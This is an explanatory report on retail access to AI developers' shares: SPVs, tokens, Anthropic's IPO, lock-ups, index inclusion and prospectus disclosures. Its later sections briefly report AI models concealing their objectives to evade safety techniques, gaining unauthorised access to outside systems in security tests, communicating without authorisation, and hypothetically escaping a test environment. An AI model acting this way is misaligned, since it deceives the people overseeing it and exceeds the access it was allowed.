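Without fees, the investor would have had $20,000. The two organisers, who put up none of the money, have taken almost half of the gain. A single layer on the same terms would have paid the investor $17,200. With two layers, the shares have to rise by about 12% before the investor gets the original $10,000 back, even if the organisers added no mark-up to the share price.

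Some sellers offer a forward contract, in which a current shareholder promises to hand over shares at a later date, typically after an IPO. Until then the buyer has only the promise, and if the share price rises sharply, the seller has a strong reason to try to avoid delivering the shares.

### Tokens

At the end of June 2025, the brokerage Robinhood announced that it would give customers in the European Union small amounts of "OpenAI tokens". Robinhood had an interest in an SPV with exposure to OpenAI. Its European arm issued blockchain tokens meant to track the value of that interest and credited them to customers in its app. Legally, the tokens were derivatives, contracts with Robinhood that track the price of something else. Customers owned no shares in OpenAI and had no direct claim on the SPV.

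OpenAI said within days that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved any transfer. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, agreed that the tokens were not technically equity but said they gave ordinary people exposure to it. Both statements are true. The Bank of Lithuania, which supervises Robinhood's European business, asked the company to explain how the tokens worked.

Other issuers sell tokens to anyone with a crypto wallet. PreStocks, on the Solana blockchain, offers a token that tracks Anthropic, again through an SPV. *Understanding the Decline of the PreStocks Token Linked to Anthropic*, published by Value The Markets, which is not among the strongest sources, reports that the token lost about 34% within a week after Anthropic repeated in May 2026 that it would not recognise such arrangements. Nothing bad had happened to Anthropic's business, and at the end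 of that month investors valued the company at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in its previous round. The fall therefore probably reflected doubt about whether the token gave holders a claim on anything.

### Transfers the developers did not authorise

Two weeks after the Robinhood announcement, OpenAI (2025) published its policy prohibiting direct or indirect transfers of its equity without its written consent. Any transfer without that consent is void. The policy explicitly covers SPVs, tokens and forward contracts, and OpenAI warns buyers that an unauthorised sale will "carry no economic value to you". A breach can also invalidate the underlying equity, so the original holder could also suffer a loss. OpenAI acknowledges that some offers of indirect exposure are legitimate.

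Anthropic (2026) went further. Its board must approve every transfer, and the company does not allow SPVs to acquire its stock at all. It told anyone who received an offer of even indirect investment to "assume that it is invalid". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's warning in May named eight trading platforms, including Forge and Hiive, and suggested that people selling Anthropic shares to the general public were probably either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless. Forge and Hiive replied that they handled only transfers the company had approved. A later version of the page omits the mention of fraud and names only one firm, but it also states that removing a name does not imply approval.

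It is less clear whether a court would agree that all these holdings are void. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) gave two reasons for doubt. First, in some SPVs an authorised shareholder stays on the register and only signs a contract to pass on the gains. The developer can hardly detect this, and the investor's main risk is that the shareholder fails to pay. Second, under Delaware law, a restriction that a company imposes after someone has acquired shares generally binds them only if they agreed to it. Axios also thought Anthropic was unlikely to enforce its rules widely, because the litigation could have delayed its IPO.

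Buyers of registered funds may face the same doubt, since VCX also held its Anthropic stake through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). Financial Samurai's account of the filings leaves unclear whether Anthropic's board had approved those vehicles. People who bought into an unauthorised Anthropic SPV will find out what they own once early shareholders are free to sell and the organisers have to deliver what they promised.

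Linqto, a platform that sold small investors interests in private companies through SPVs, filed for bankruptcy in July 2025, and its new managers said that around 13,000 customers might not own what they thought they had bought. In 2022 the SEC sued StraightPath, which had raised about $410 million for funds that supposedly held shares in companies approaching an IPO. The SEC alleged that the firm had mixed investors' money and did not have all the shares it had sold. In both cases the problem was that investors could not check what the intermediary held, rather than an AI developer's transfer rules.

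Regulators have mostly warned about tokens. In September 2025 Natasha Cazenave, executive director of the European Securities and Markets Authority, said that tokenised stocks could mislead buyers into thinking they were becoming shareholders. SEC staff wrote in January 2026 that holders of a third party's token may be exposed to that party's bankruptcy, a risk that direct shareholders would not face.

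### The argument over wider access

The main argument for letting more people into private markets is fairness. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November, after years of earlier gains. Almost all of these gains went to funds, large companies, staff and people who were already rich. Kiplinger's *You Can Now Invest in Hot Private Tech Companies* adds that buyers often needed the right connections as well as wealth. Fundrise's chief executive, Benjamin Miller, describes his fund's mission as democratising access. If companies stay private until they are worth a trillion dollars, a rule that keeps ordinary savers out until then protects them from losses but also makes them miss some large gains.

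US policy has been moving toward giving the public more access to private investments. In 2025 the SEC's staff stopped requiring funds sold to the general public to limit private funds to 15% of their assets, and President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier to include private investments in workplace pension plans. The INVEST Act would stop the SEC from restricting how much closed-end funds invest in private funds.

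Opponents answer that small investors usually get in later than insiders, at a higher price, with extra fees and sometimes with doubtful title. VCX's record mostly supports them, though it also shows that the terms matter a great deal. People who invested before the listing paid NAV, faced no wealth test and got a real stake in Anthropic's rise. Those who bought in the first week on the exchange had the same assets behind each share but lost most of their money. But on 20 November the shares were also about 25% below the NAV at which the fund had listed eight months earlier, so a fair entry price had not been enough either. The early investors could not sell during the price spike, and by November the shares traded below the value of the fund's assets.

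There is a reasonable case for wider access through a registered fund that sells and redeems its shares at net asset value, if the fund values its holdings often and discloses them. The case is much weaker for third-party tokens and stacked SPVs (SPVs that hold stakes in other SPVs), because buyers can have trouble proving that they own anything, even if they are right about the developer's prospects.

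## Buying shares in a public offering

A public offering avoids most of the problems with funds, SPVs and tokens. The buyer gets the company's own shares at the same price as everyone else, with no layers of fees and no doubt about title. But shares in a popular offering are hard to get, because the underwriters receive orders for several times as many as they have. People who miss out can only buy on the exchange, often at a much higher price.

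### From the draft to the price

Anthropic's shares began trading five and a half months after its first filing. On 1 June 2026 the company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, which it said gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review (Anthropic, 2026). Filing confidentially lets a company drop its plan before competitors can read its accounts.

The company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where executives and underwriters present the company to large investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Fifteen days later it proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

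A price range invites orders but doesn't bind the company. The underwriters keep an order book of how many shares each investor wants and sometimes the most they would pay. If the book fills quickly, the company can raise the price, sell more shares, or both. Anthropic did both on 18 November, when it sold 980 million shares at $83. That was 19% more shares than planned and 6% above the top of the price range, going by the figures in Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83*. The original plan would have raised at most $64 billion, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic set the price 23 days after publicly filing its S-1. The forecasting company FutureSearch found a median of 27.5 days for 22 large US offerings since 2019, so investors had slightly less time than usual to read a very long document.

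Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced that evening. The sellers were the co-founders, who received about $2 billion between them. SpaceX had not let existing holders sell in its offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

Anthropic also gave the underwriters a 30-day option, known as a greenshoe, to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price. Underwriters usually sell these extra shares to investors before they have them. If the market price rises above the offer price, they use the option to get the shares from the company. If it falls below the offer price, they can buy the shares for less on the exchange, which helps support the price.

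By 20 November, Anthropic's underwriters had fully used their option to buy extra shares. That brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, and a private sale to business partners brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Because they had used the whole option, the underwriters probably had no extra shares left to buy back when the price fell below $83 a few days later.

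### Who gets shares at the offer price

Investors ordered nearly $500 billion of Anthropic shares, about six times the amount on sale. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) warns that such orders are nonbinding and padded. An investor who expects to receive a sixth of their order has reason to ask for six times what they want, so the order book shows that demand exceeded supply but not by how much.

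The underwriters then decide with the company who gets shares, and in the United States they don't have to publish the result. About 1,200 institutions placed orders and more than half got nothing, according to 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. European institutions did especially badly.

Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering, or 196 million shares worth $16.3 billion, for retail investors. Companies may do this partly for their own benefit. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook called retail money "less sensitive to price", as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*.

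A retail investor orders shares through a broker. The underwriters allocate a block of shares to the broker, which divides it among its customers by lottery, in proportion to their orders, or by another method it chooses. Steven Quirk, an executive at the brokerage Robinhood, said its customers had wanted far more Anthropic shares than Robinhood received, but that everyone who wanted shares got at least one.

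The crypto platform Binance Wallet offered tokens tied to Anthropic shares at the offer price but could not get enough shares to meet demand, so it promised customers refunds and free tokens. *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a similar shortfall at SpaceX's offering.

### Three buyers

Trading in a new share starts with an auction. The exchange collects buy and sell orders and picks the price at which the most shares can be traded. Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares reached $115.10 and later fell below $92.80, according to 中财网. They closed just above $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

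| Buyer | Price paid | At the close on 19 November (about $97) | At the close on 20 November ($88.30) | At the close on 3 December ($121.04) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received shares in the offering | $83 | +17% | +6% | +46% |
| Bought at the first trade | $111.50 | −13% | −21% | +9% |
| Order went unfilled, bought nothing | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump from $83 to $111.50 happened before anyone could buy on the exchange, so all of it went to people who already had shares. News reports that a share "rose 34% on its debut" describe a gain that someone who bought that morning could not have made.

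Many retail investors fell somewhere between the first and third rows. Someone who ordered 100 shares for $8,300 and received one made about $14 on the first day. Many brokers also discourage customers from selling for a quick profit, known as flipping, by restricting access to later offerings for anyone who sells within about 30 days.

Retail investors traded more on Anthropic's first day than on the first day of any other IPO since at least 2012, the research firm Vanda estimated that afternoon. It expected their purchases and sales to total $700 million to $800 million, which would be under 1% of the day's trading of 857 million shares, worth roughly $85 billion. Retail investors sold nearly as much as they bought, so their net purchases were only $50 million to $60 million, about half as much as on SpaceX's first day.

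### The price since

Technology shares fell worldwide on the second day. SoftBank, the listed proxy for OpenAI, lost 14.5% (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). By 24 November, Anthropic's shares were below their offer price (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). They then gained 34% in the week to 2 December (Moadel, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, 2026).

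On 4 December the shares reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At that price, someone who bought at the first trade was ahead by less than 3%. How well any of the three buyers did depends heavily on the day used to measure their returns.

### Lock-ups

In a lock-up, existing shareholders promise not to sell for a period after an offering, commonly 180 days. Without one, founders, staff and early investors could all sell at once, so new buyers would demand a lower price. Shareholders normally make this promise to the underwriters, who can release them from it early.

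Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The figures below are from the final prospectus, as reported by the fund manager Michael Kramer in his MarketWatch column *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
| --- | --- |
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, officers and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
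| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Over the following year | The rest, in batches after each earnings report |

The public offering covered only 8.4% of Anthropic's issued shares. By 2 February, the number of freely tradable shares will have risen from 1.13 billion to about 2.75 billion. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including staff awards and convertible notes.

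Kramer expects this supply to weigh on the price. But buyers know the dates in advance, and research on earlier offerings suggests that they mostly allow for them. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied nearly 2,000 lock-ups at American companies and found that the share price fell by about 1.5% more than the market around the day a lock-up ended. That is a small effect, but few of those companies released stock worth nearly as much. At $114.44 a share, the 15 December batch alone is worth about $35 billion.

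Anthropic's shares have risen since Kramer wrote, although staff could already sell 315 million of them. The rise is weak evidence about his argument, since the first of the later batches is still ten days away.

Staff face a different risk because the price may fall while they wait to sell. Shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that went public in 2026, had fallen sharply after six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Investors who bought in that offering lost money, as did employees who had kept their shares.

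### SpaceX and the Hong Kong listings

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion. Its shares were somewhat easier to get than Anthropic's. About a third of the investors who placed orders received nothing, compared with more than half of the institutions that ordered Anthropic shares. Retail investors were also keener to buy SpaceX on the first day of trading, with net purchases of $118 million.

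SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 13% soon after the market opened on 5 August, which cut the company's value by $210 billion, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. Those figures imply that SpaceX was worth about $1.6 trillion before the fall and $1.4 trillion after it. Anyone who bought at the offer price had therefore probably lost money by then, although the $1.8 trillion valuation may count more shares than the later figures do.

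Hong Kong is more open about who gets shares. Companies listing there reserve part of an offering for the public, and must publish how many people applied and what fraction of the requested shares they allotted at each order size. When Zhipu and MiniMax listed there in January, Zhipu's shares rose about 13% on the first day and MiniMax's roughly doubled.

### The winner's curse

Even when first-day gains like these are the average, a small investor who orders shares in every offering can lose money. Kevin Rock explained why in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986). He assumed that some investors know which offerings are good, order heavily in those and stay out of the rest. Everyone else orders the same amount every time, so they get few shares in the good offerings and plenty in the bad ones. This is an example of the winner's curse, because getting the shares they ordered is a sign that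 better-informed investors didn't want them.

Suppose there are two offerings of equal size. One returns 20% and the other loses 10%, so the average return is 5%. A retail investor orders $1,000 of each:

- In the good offering, informed investors compete for the shares and the retail investor gets a quarter of the order, or $250. The gain is $50.
- In the bad offering, the informed investors stay away and the retail investor gets the full $1,000. The loss is $100.

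The investor has put in $1,250 and lost $50, which is 4%. In general, if the good offering returns g, the bad one loses b, and the investor gets a fraction a of the order in the good one and all of it in the bad one, the average return is

(ag − b) / (1 + a)

The investor breaks even only if a is at least b/g, which here means getting half of the order in the good offering.

Retail investors who kept losing 4% would eventually stop ordering. Rock assumed that informed investors can't buy everything, so companies need retail investors' money and have to set lower prices to keep them. If both companies in the example cut their offer price by 4%, the returns become +25% and −6.25%. The retail investor now breaks even, gaining $62.50 on the good offering and losing the same amount on the bad one. The average return on the two offerings rises to 9.4%, and informed investors earn all of the profit.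 Rock explained the large average first-day gain as compensation to uninformed investors for getting more shares in bad offerings than in good ones.

Singapore offered a good test of this, because companies there allocated shares by lottery and published the odds. Francis Koh and Terry Walter (1989) found an average first-day return of 27%. Once they adjusted for an ordinary applicant's chance of getting shares, the average return fell to about 1%.

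### Whether the 2026 offerings fit

Anthropic's offering fits Rock's model in part. Investors wanted far more shares than were available, and those who got some made money on the first day. Anthropic and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at about $14 per share below that day's closing price, giving up roughly $14 billion.

In Rock's model, informed institutions crowd out retail investors, but in Anthropic's offering most institutions got nothing, and up to a fifth of the shares were reserved for retail investors, where institutions couldn't take them. Retail investors can still crowd each other out, as Robinhood's customers evidently did, so the reserve weakens the winner's curse without ending it.

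Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt (1989) offered another explanation for the low price. They argued that underwriters underprice popular offerings to reward institutions for revealing how much they would pay. If so, shares priced above their range should still jump when trading starts, as Anthropic's did.

Rock's model also depends on there being bad offerings in which retail investors get all the shares they ask for. Among the large offerings, SpaceX's comes closest, since fewer investors missed out and the shares later fell. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence, because a third of investors still got nothing and the model concerns the price when trading starts, not two months later. US underwriters don't publish what fraction of retail orders they filled, so outsiders can't do Koh and Walter's calculation for either company.

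On the present evidence, retail investors in Anthropic's offering were hurt less by the winner's curse than by buying at the open. Rock's model doesn't cover that mistake. It describes investors who pay the offer price for shares in a bad company, but Anthropic was popular, and anyone who bought at $111.50 paid a third more than the offer price.

### Becoming an owner through an index fund

Many people will soon own Anthropic shares through index funds, without having ordered them. An index is a list of companies with a weight for each, and an index fund buys shares in the companies on the list. The Nasdaq-100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. More than 200 products with over $800 billion in assets track it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

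The Nasdaq-100's new fast-entry rule lets a large newly listed company join after as few as 15 trading days, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). SpaceX joined under this rule earlier in 2026. Anthropic will instead join in the index's annual revision, before trading opens on 21 December, about a month after its listing.

Inquisitr cites an estimate that index funds will buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $4.6 billion. At those amounts, Anthropic would make up about 0.6% to 0.75% of the funds' $800 billion, or $58 to $75 of every $10,000 a saver holds in a Nasdaq-100 fund. That is a low weight for a company worth more than $1.5 trillion, presumably because the index makes some allowance for shares that the public can't yet buy. If so, the funds may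 have to buy more as the lock-ups end.

Index funds have to buy at whatever the price is, but this doesn't guarantee a rise, because other traders know the date too and can buy first and sell to the funds. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that joining the S&P 500, another big American index, lifted a company's share price by more than 7% on average in the 1990s and by less than 1% in the 2010s. Anthropic's shares rose 8% on 3 December, but Nasdaq didn't announce its decision to add the company to the Nasdaq-100 until late that day, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The shares were falling by the next morning.

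Fast entry into an index has a reasonable purpose. People buy index funds to own the market as it is, and a fund that left out one of the market's largest companies for a year would not let them do so. The fund would also pay more for the shares if the price rose while it waited.

The drawback is that savers buy before the price has had much time to settle. Anthropic will enter the index before publishing its first annual report as a listed company, and six days after holders of another 303 million shares become free to sell. If they all sold, index funds would buy at most about a sixth of those shares. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to Stan. Anthropic would make up less than 1% of a fund, so a fall in its shares alone could do little damage to any one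 saver. But savers' exposure to AI grows as more AI companies join the index, and Nasdaq-100 funds already hold Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose shares also depend partly on AI spending.

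## What investors can and cannot know about a frontier AI developer

When the sellers of an AI developer's shares know more about the company than the buyers do, some buyers can end up overpaying, and the market can even shut down altogether. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how such information asymmetry can shut down a market, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one).

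Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $10,000, spread evenly, and a buyer would value any given car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to be sold, but only the owners know what their cars are worth. If buyers offer $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on sale is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer. Buyers who realise this cut their offer to $4,500, the better cars leave the market, and the average falls again. At any price p, the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so a buyer who understands this never buys.

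Real markets survive because many people sell for reasons unrelated to quality, and because guarantees, brand names and licences help buyers trust sellers. US securities law gives buyers of newly issued shares something like a guarantee. The company must publish its accounts and may have to compensate people who lose money because its prospectus was false.

### Finances, capability and safety

A developer's managers and finance staff see its financial results first. Large investors may see them next, since US rules let a company show figures to big institutions before an IPO. The public gets them in the IPO filing, Form S-1, and then every quarter. Once a company has listed, Regulation FD bars it from sharing results with selected investors first, so outsiders should all learn them at the same time.

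Well before customers can try a new model, the developer's researchers know how it performs. Outsiders can judge it only after release. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4% on the revenue figure, which he thinks is because people already knew about the models. Outsiders can't yet judge the next model, and that is a serious gap at Anthropic because its core plan, on Mowshowitz's reading, is for its models to speed up the development of their successors.

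Customers can't observe most safety information, such as test results, incidents and near misses, by using the product. They find out when the developer publishes it, when a journalist or a court obtains it, or when the harm is too large to hide. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the state keeps individual reports confidential.

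Managers can be badly informed too. OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team noticed its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026, but nobody at the time alerted more senior staff to its significance.

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and in the one on Mythos Preview it judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". US securities law requires an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in an S-1, but it doesn't require anyone to check a judgement like that.

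### How good the outside estimates were

Before October 2026, outsiders learned about Anthropic from leaks, its own announcements and the filings of companies that did business with it. capefearadvisors found an Anthropic contract worth $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's prospectus and a 20-year data-centre lease in a filing by TeraWulf. The cloud company CoreWeave announced a $6.8 billion deal with Anthropic in a press release but did not mention it in any of its SEC filings.

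The most detailed analysis was probably *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the data firm PitchBook. The table compares its figures, and others from before the filing, with what Anthropic later disclosed.

| | Before the filing | Anthropic's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion (forecast) | $11.6 billion |
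| Second-quarter operating profit, leaving out staff stock awards | $559 million | about $2.2 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue, second quarter | 56 cents (forecast) | 48 cents |
| Compute commitments | about $180 billion | $895.4 billion |

The leaks were good on revenue. They implied $15.7 billion for the first half of the year, and the S-1 gave $16.3 billion. They were too gloomy about profit. Rolfes thought that stock awards might turn the second quarter's operating profit into a loss, but Anthropic made $974 million even after paying them. (The $2.2 billion in the table also leaves out some charitable donations, so the two profit figures are not perfectly comparable.)

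In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found only about $180 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's own announcements. The first S-1 gave no total, only the words "more than $" followed by an empty space (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Readers who added up the individual contracts got roughly $800 billion, and an amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion. Contracts that Anthropic signed in the autumn explain some of the difference from AllMind's figure, but people relying on the company's announcements could not have known about most of these obligations.

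AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion of the total falls due within a year of 30 September, and that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. Around $213.8 billion comes from arrangements with termination rights or with conditions still to be met. The remaining commitments, about $680 billion, are harder to get out of if growth stalls.

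The S-1 settled much of this, but it could not establish what Anthropic was worth. In June, Rolfes had estimated its fair value at between $180 billion and $1.65 trillion, depending on its 2030 revenue and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. A prospectus can disclose the margin, but not revenue for 2030, which even people inside Anthropic don't know.

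### Where the $80.7 billion loss came from

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses of any company. Most of it, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. A simplified example shows how such a charge arises:

1. A company borrows $1 billion and gives the lender a note that converts into shares at $5 each, or 200 million shares.
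2. The share price rises to $20. The lender could now exchange the note for $4 billion of shares, so the note is worth at least $4 billion.
3. The company has to show the note in its accounts at its current value. Its debt rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, and it records a loss of $3 billion.
4. The lender converts. The company hands over 200 million shares and no cash, and the debt disappears.

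Anthropic's operating loss, the loss from running the business, was only $693 million. Items outside operations account for the remaining $7.7 billion or so of its total loss. Over the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

The charge does reflect dilution, a cost to shareholders, because the company in the example issued shares for $5 that it could have sold for $20. But the charge grows when the share price rises and would become a gain if the price collapsed, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

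Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion in the half-year, but that figure excludes staff stock awards, which also dilute shareholders. Mowshowitz is therefore a little generous in calling the company profitable.

The notes produced another large charge over the summer. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

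### The missing quarter

On the day of the filing, Marcus (2026) complained in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* that parts of the filing omitted third-quarter results. He wanted to see whether demand was weakening as customers turned to cheaper models. Rolfes had also singled out that quarter, because Anthropic would start paying full price for SpaceX's computers in July.

Mowshowitz attributed the omission to lack of time. He replied that readers could work out some of the figures from the rest of the document, and that Anthropic would probably include them in its next amendment.

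Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

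The missing quarter was worse than the one before it, and Marcus was right to ask for it. But investors had the results 16 days before Anthropic set its offer price, so it is hard to argue that the company was hiding them. The leaked results were worse than the official ones. Bloomberg had reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and the amendment gave 15%.

### Ninety-four pages of risk factors

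Anthropic used about 94 pages of its prospectus to describe the risks of buying its shares. SpaceX used 38, as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. An early draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September had about 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026).

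Much of the section covers ordinary subjects such as competition, regulation and keeping staff. Anthropic also warns of lasting damage to its reputation from its dispute with the Pentagon. The stranger warnings concern the technology itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out several:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.
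- Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.
- Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned (whether their aims match what their developer intends) "may decline as a result".
- Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
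- A catastrophe could cause more harm than any one insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

The warning about measurement matters most for what investors can know, because no disclosure rule can make a company reveal what it hasn't found out. In Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows the car's quality. But if a model can hide its aims from the people testing it, Anthropic may not know how safe its own product is.

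The insurance warning means that, without enough cover, Anthropic would bear the cost of a catastrophe until its money ran out, and the victims would bear the rest.

### Whether the warnings inform anybody

Risk factors also protect the company that writes them, because shareholders will struggle to persuade a court that it misled them about a danger it described prominently. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every risk but little reason to say which are likely. Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic had played down the danger, also found most of the S-1 to be repetitive boilerplate.

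Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggested that the range of risks Anthropic lists, from slower revenue growth to human extinction, shows how hard the company is for public investors to judge. Such a list does not help anyone decide what to pay for a share.

Research on other companies suggests that detail makes a warning useful. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016) that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors named particular people, places and amounts.

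By this standard, Anthropic's section is uneven. Anthropic gives no probability for its existential warning, although Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On first-half revenue alone, that is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, and Anthropic would presumably lose some of it by enforcing its rules better.

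The November amendment added a more revealing risk factor. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a new warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. The policy is Anthropic's own framework for matching safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and on what it expected of future models. Outsiders therefore got private information about capability from a section they might have skipped as boilerplate.

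Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing's risk section counts harms to the public only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. The section mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" explaining, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

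He is right about what a prospectus is for, and investors would also learn something from his proposal, since harm to the public can expose a developer to lawsuits and regulation. But some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have nothing to do with Anthropic's products, and no single developer could report on them.

The usual defence of risk factors is that American markets require companies to disclose what could go wrong before they take anyone's money, as the strategist Brian Mulberry told Ortutay. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) makes a better argument. Anthropic's executives had talked about existential risk for years in essays and interviews, where being wrong had few consequences for them, but a misleading statement in a prospectus can make the company liable. This liability gives Anthropic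 a reason not to understate the danger, though it does much less to discourage vagueness.

### When a safety failure is a material fact

US securities law mostly concerns material facts. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size.

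Suppose a safety test result means that a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 10% chance of having to delay its main model, and the delay would reduce its value by $30 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value, which is probably too small to matter to most investors. If the chance is 50% and the delay would cost $150 billion, the expected loss is $75 billion, or 5%. Accountants often use 5% as a rough threshold for what matters to investors, but the SEC's staff have warned against relying on any percentage alone.

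A near miss with no direct cost can still be material if it contradicts something the company has told investors. If a developer has said that its test environments are sealed, a model's escape from one is important even if the model does nothing outside.

Some large investors treat safety as important. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He is also an elected politician, so his request is only modest evidence of what a reasonable investor would think.

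A company doesn't have to disclose every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements. The company must disclose a fact only if another rule requires it or if silence would make its earlier statements misleading.

Few of those other rules suit AI. Since 2023, for example, the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding they are material. But the rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so it might well not apply if a developer's model broke into someone else's systems during a test.

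### Liability for a false prospectus

The strongest protection for buyers in an IPO is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It applies if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that was required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company has almost no defence, but directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

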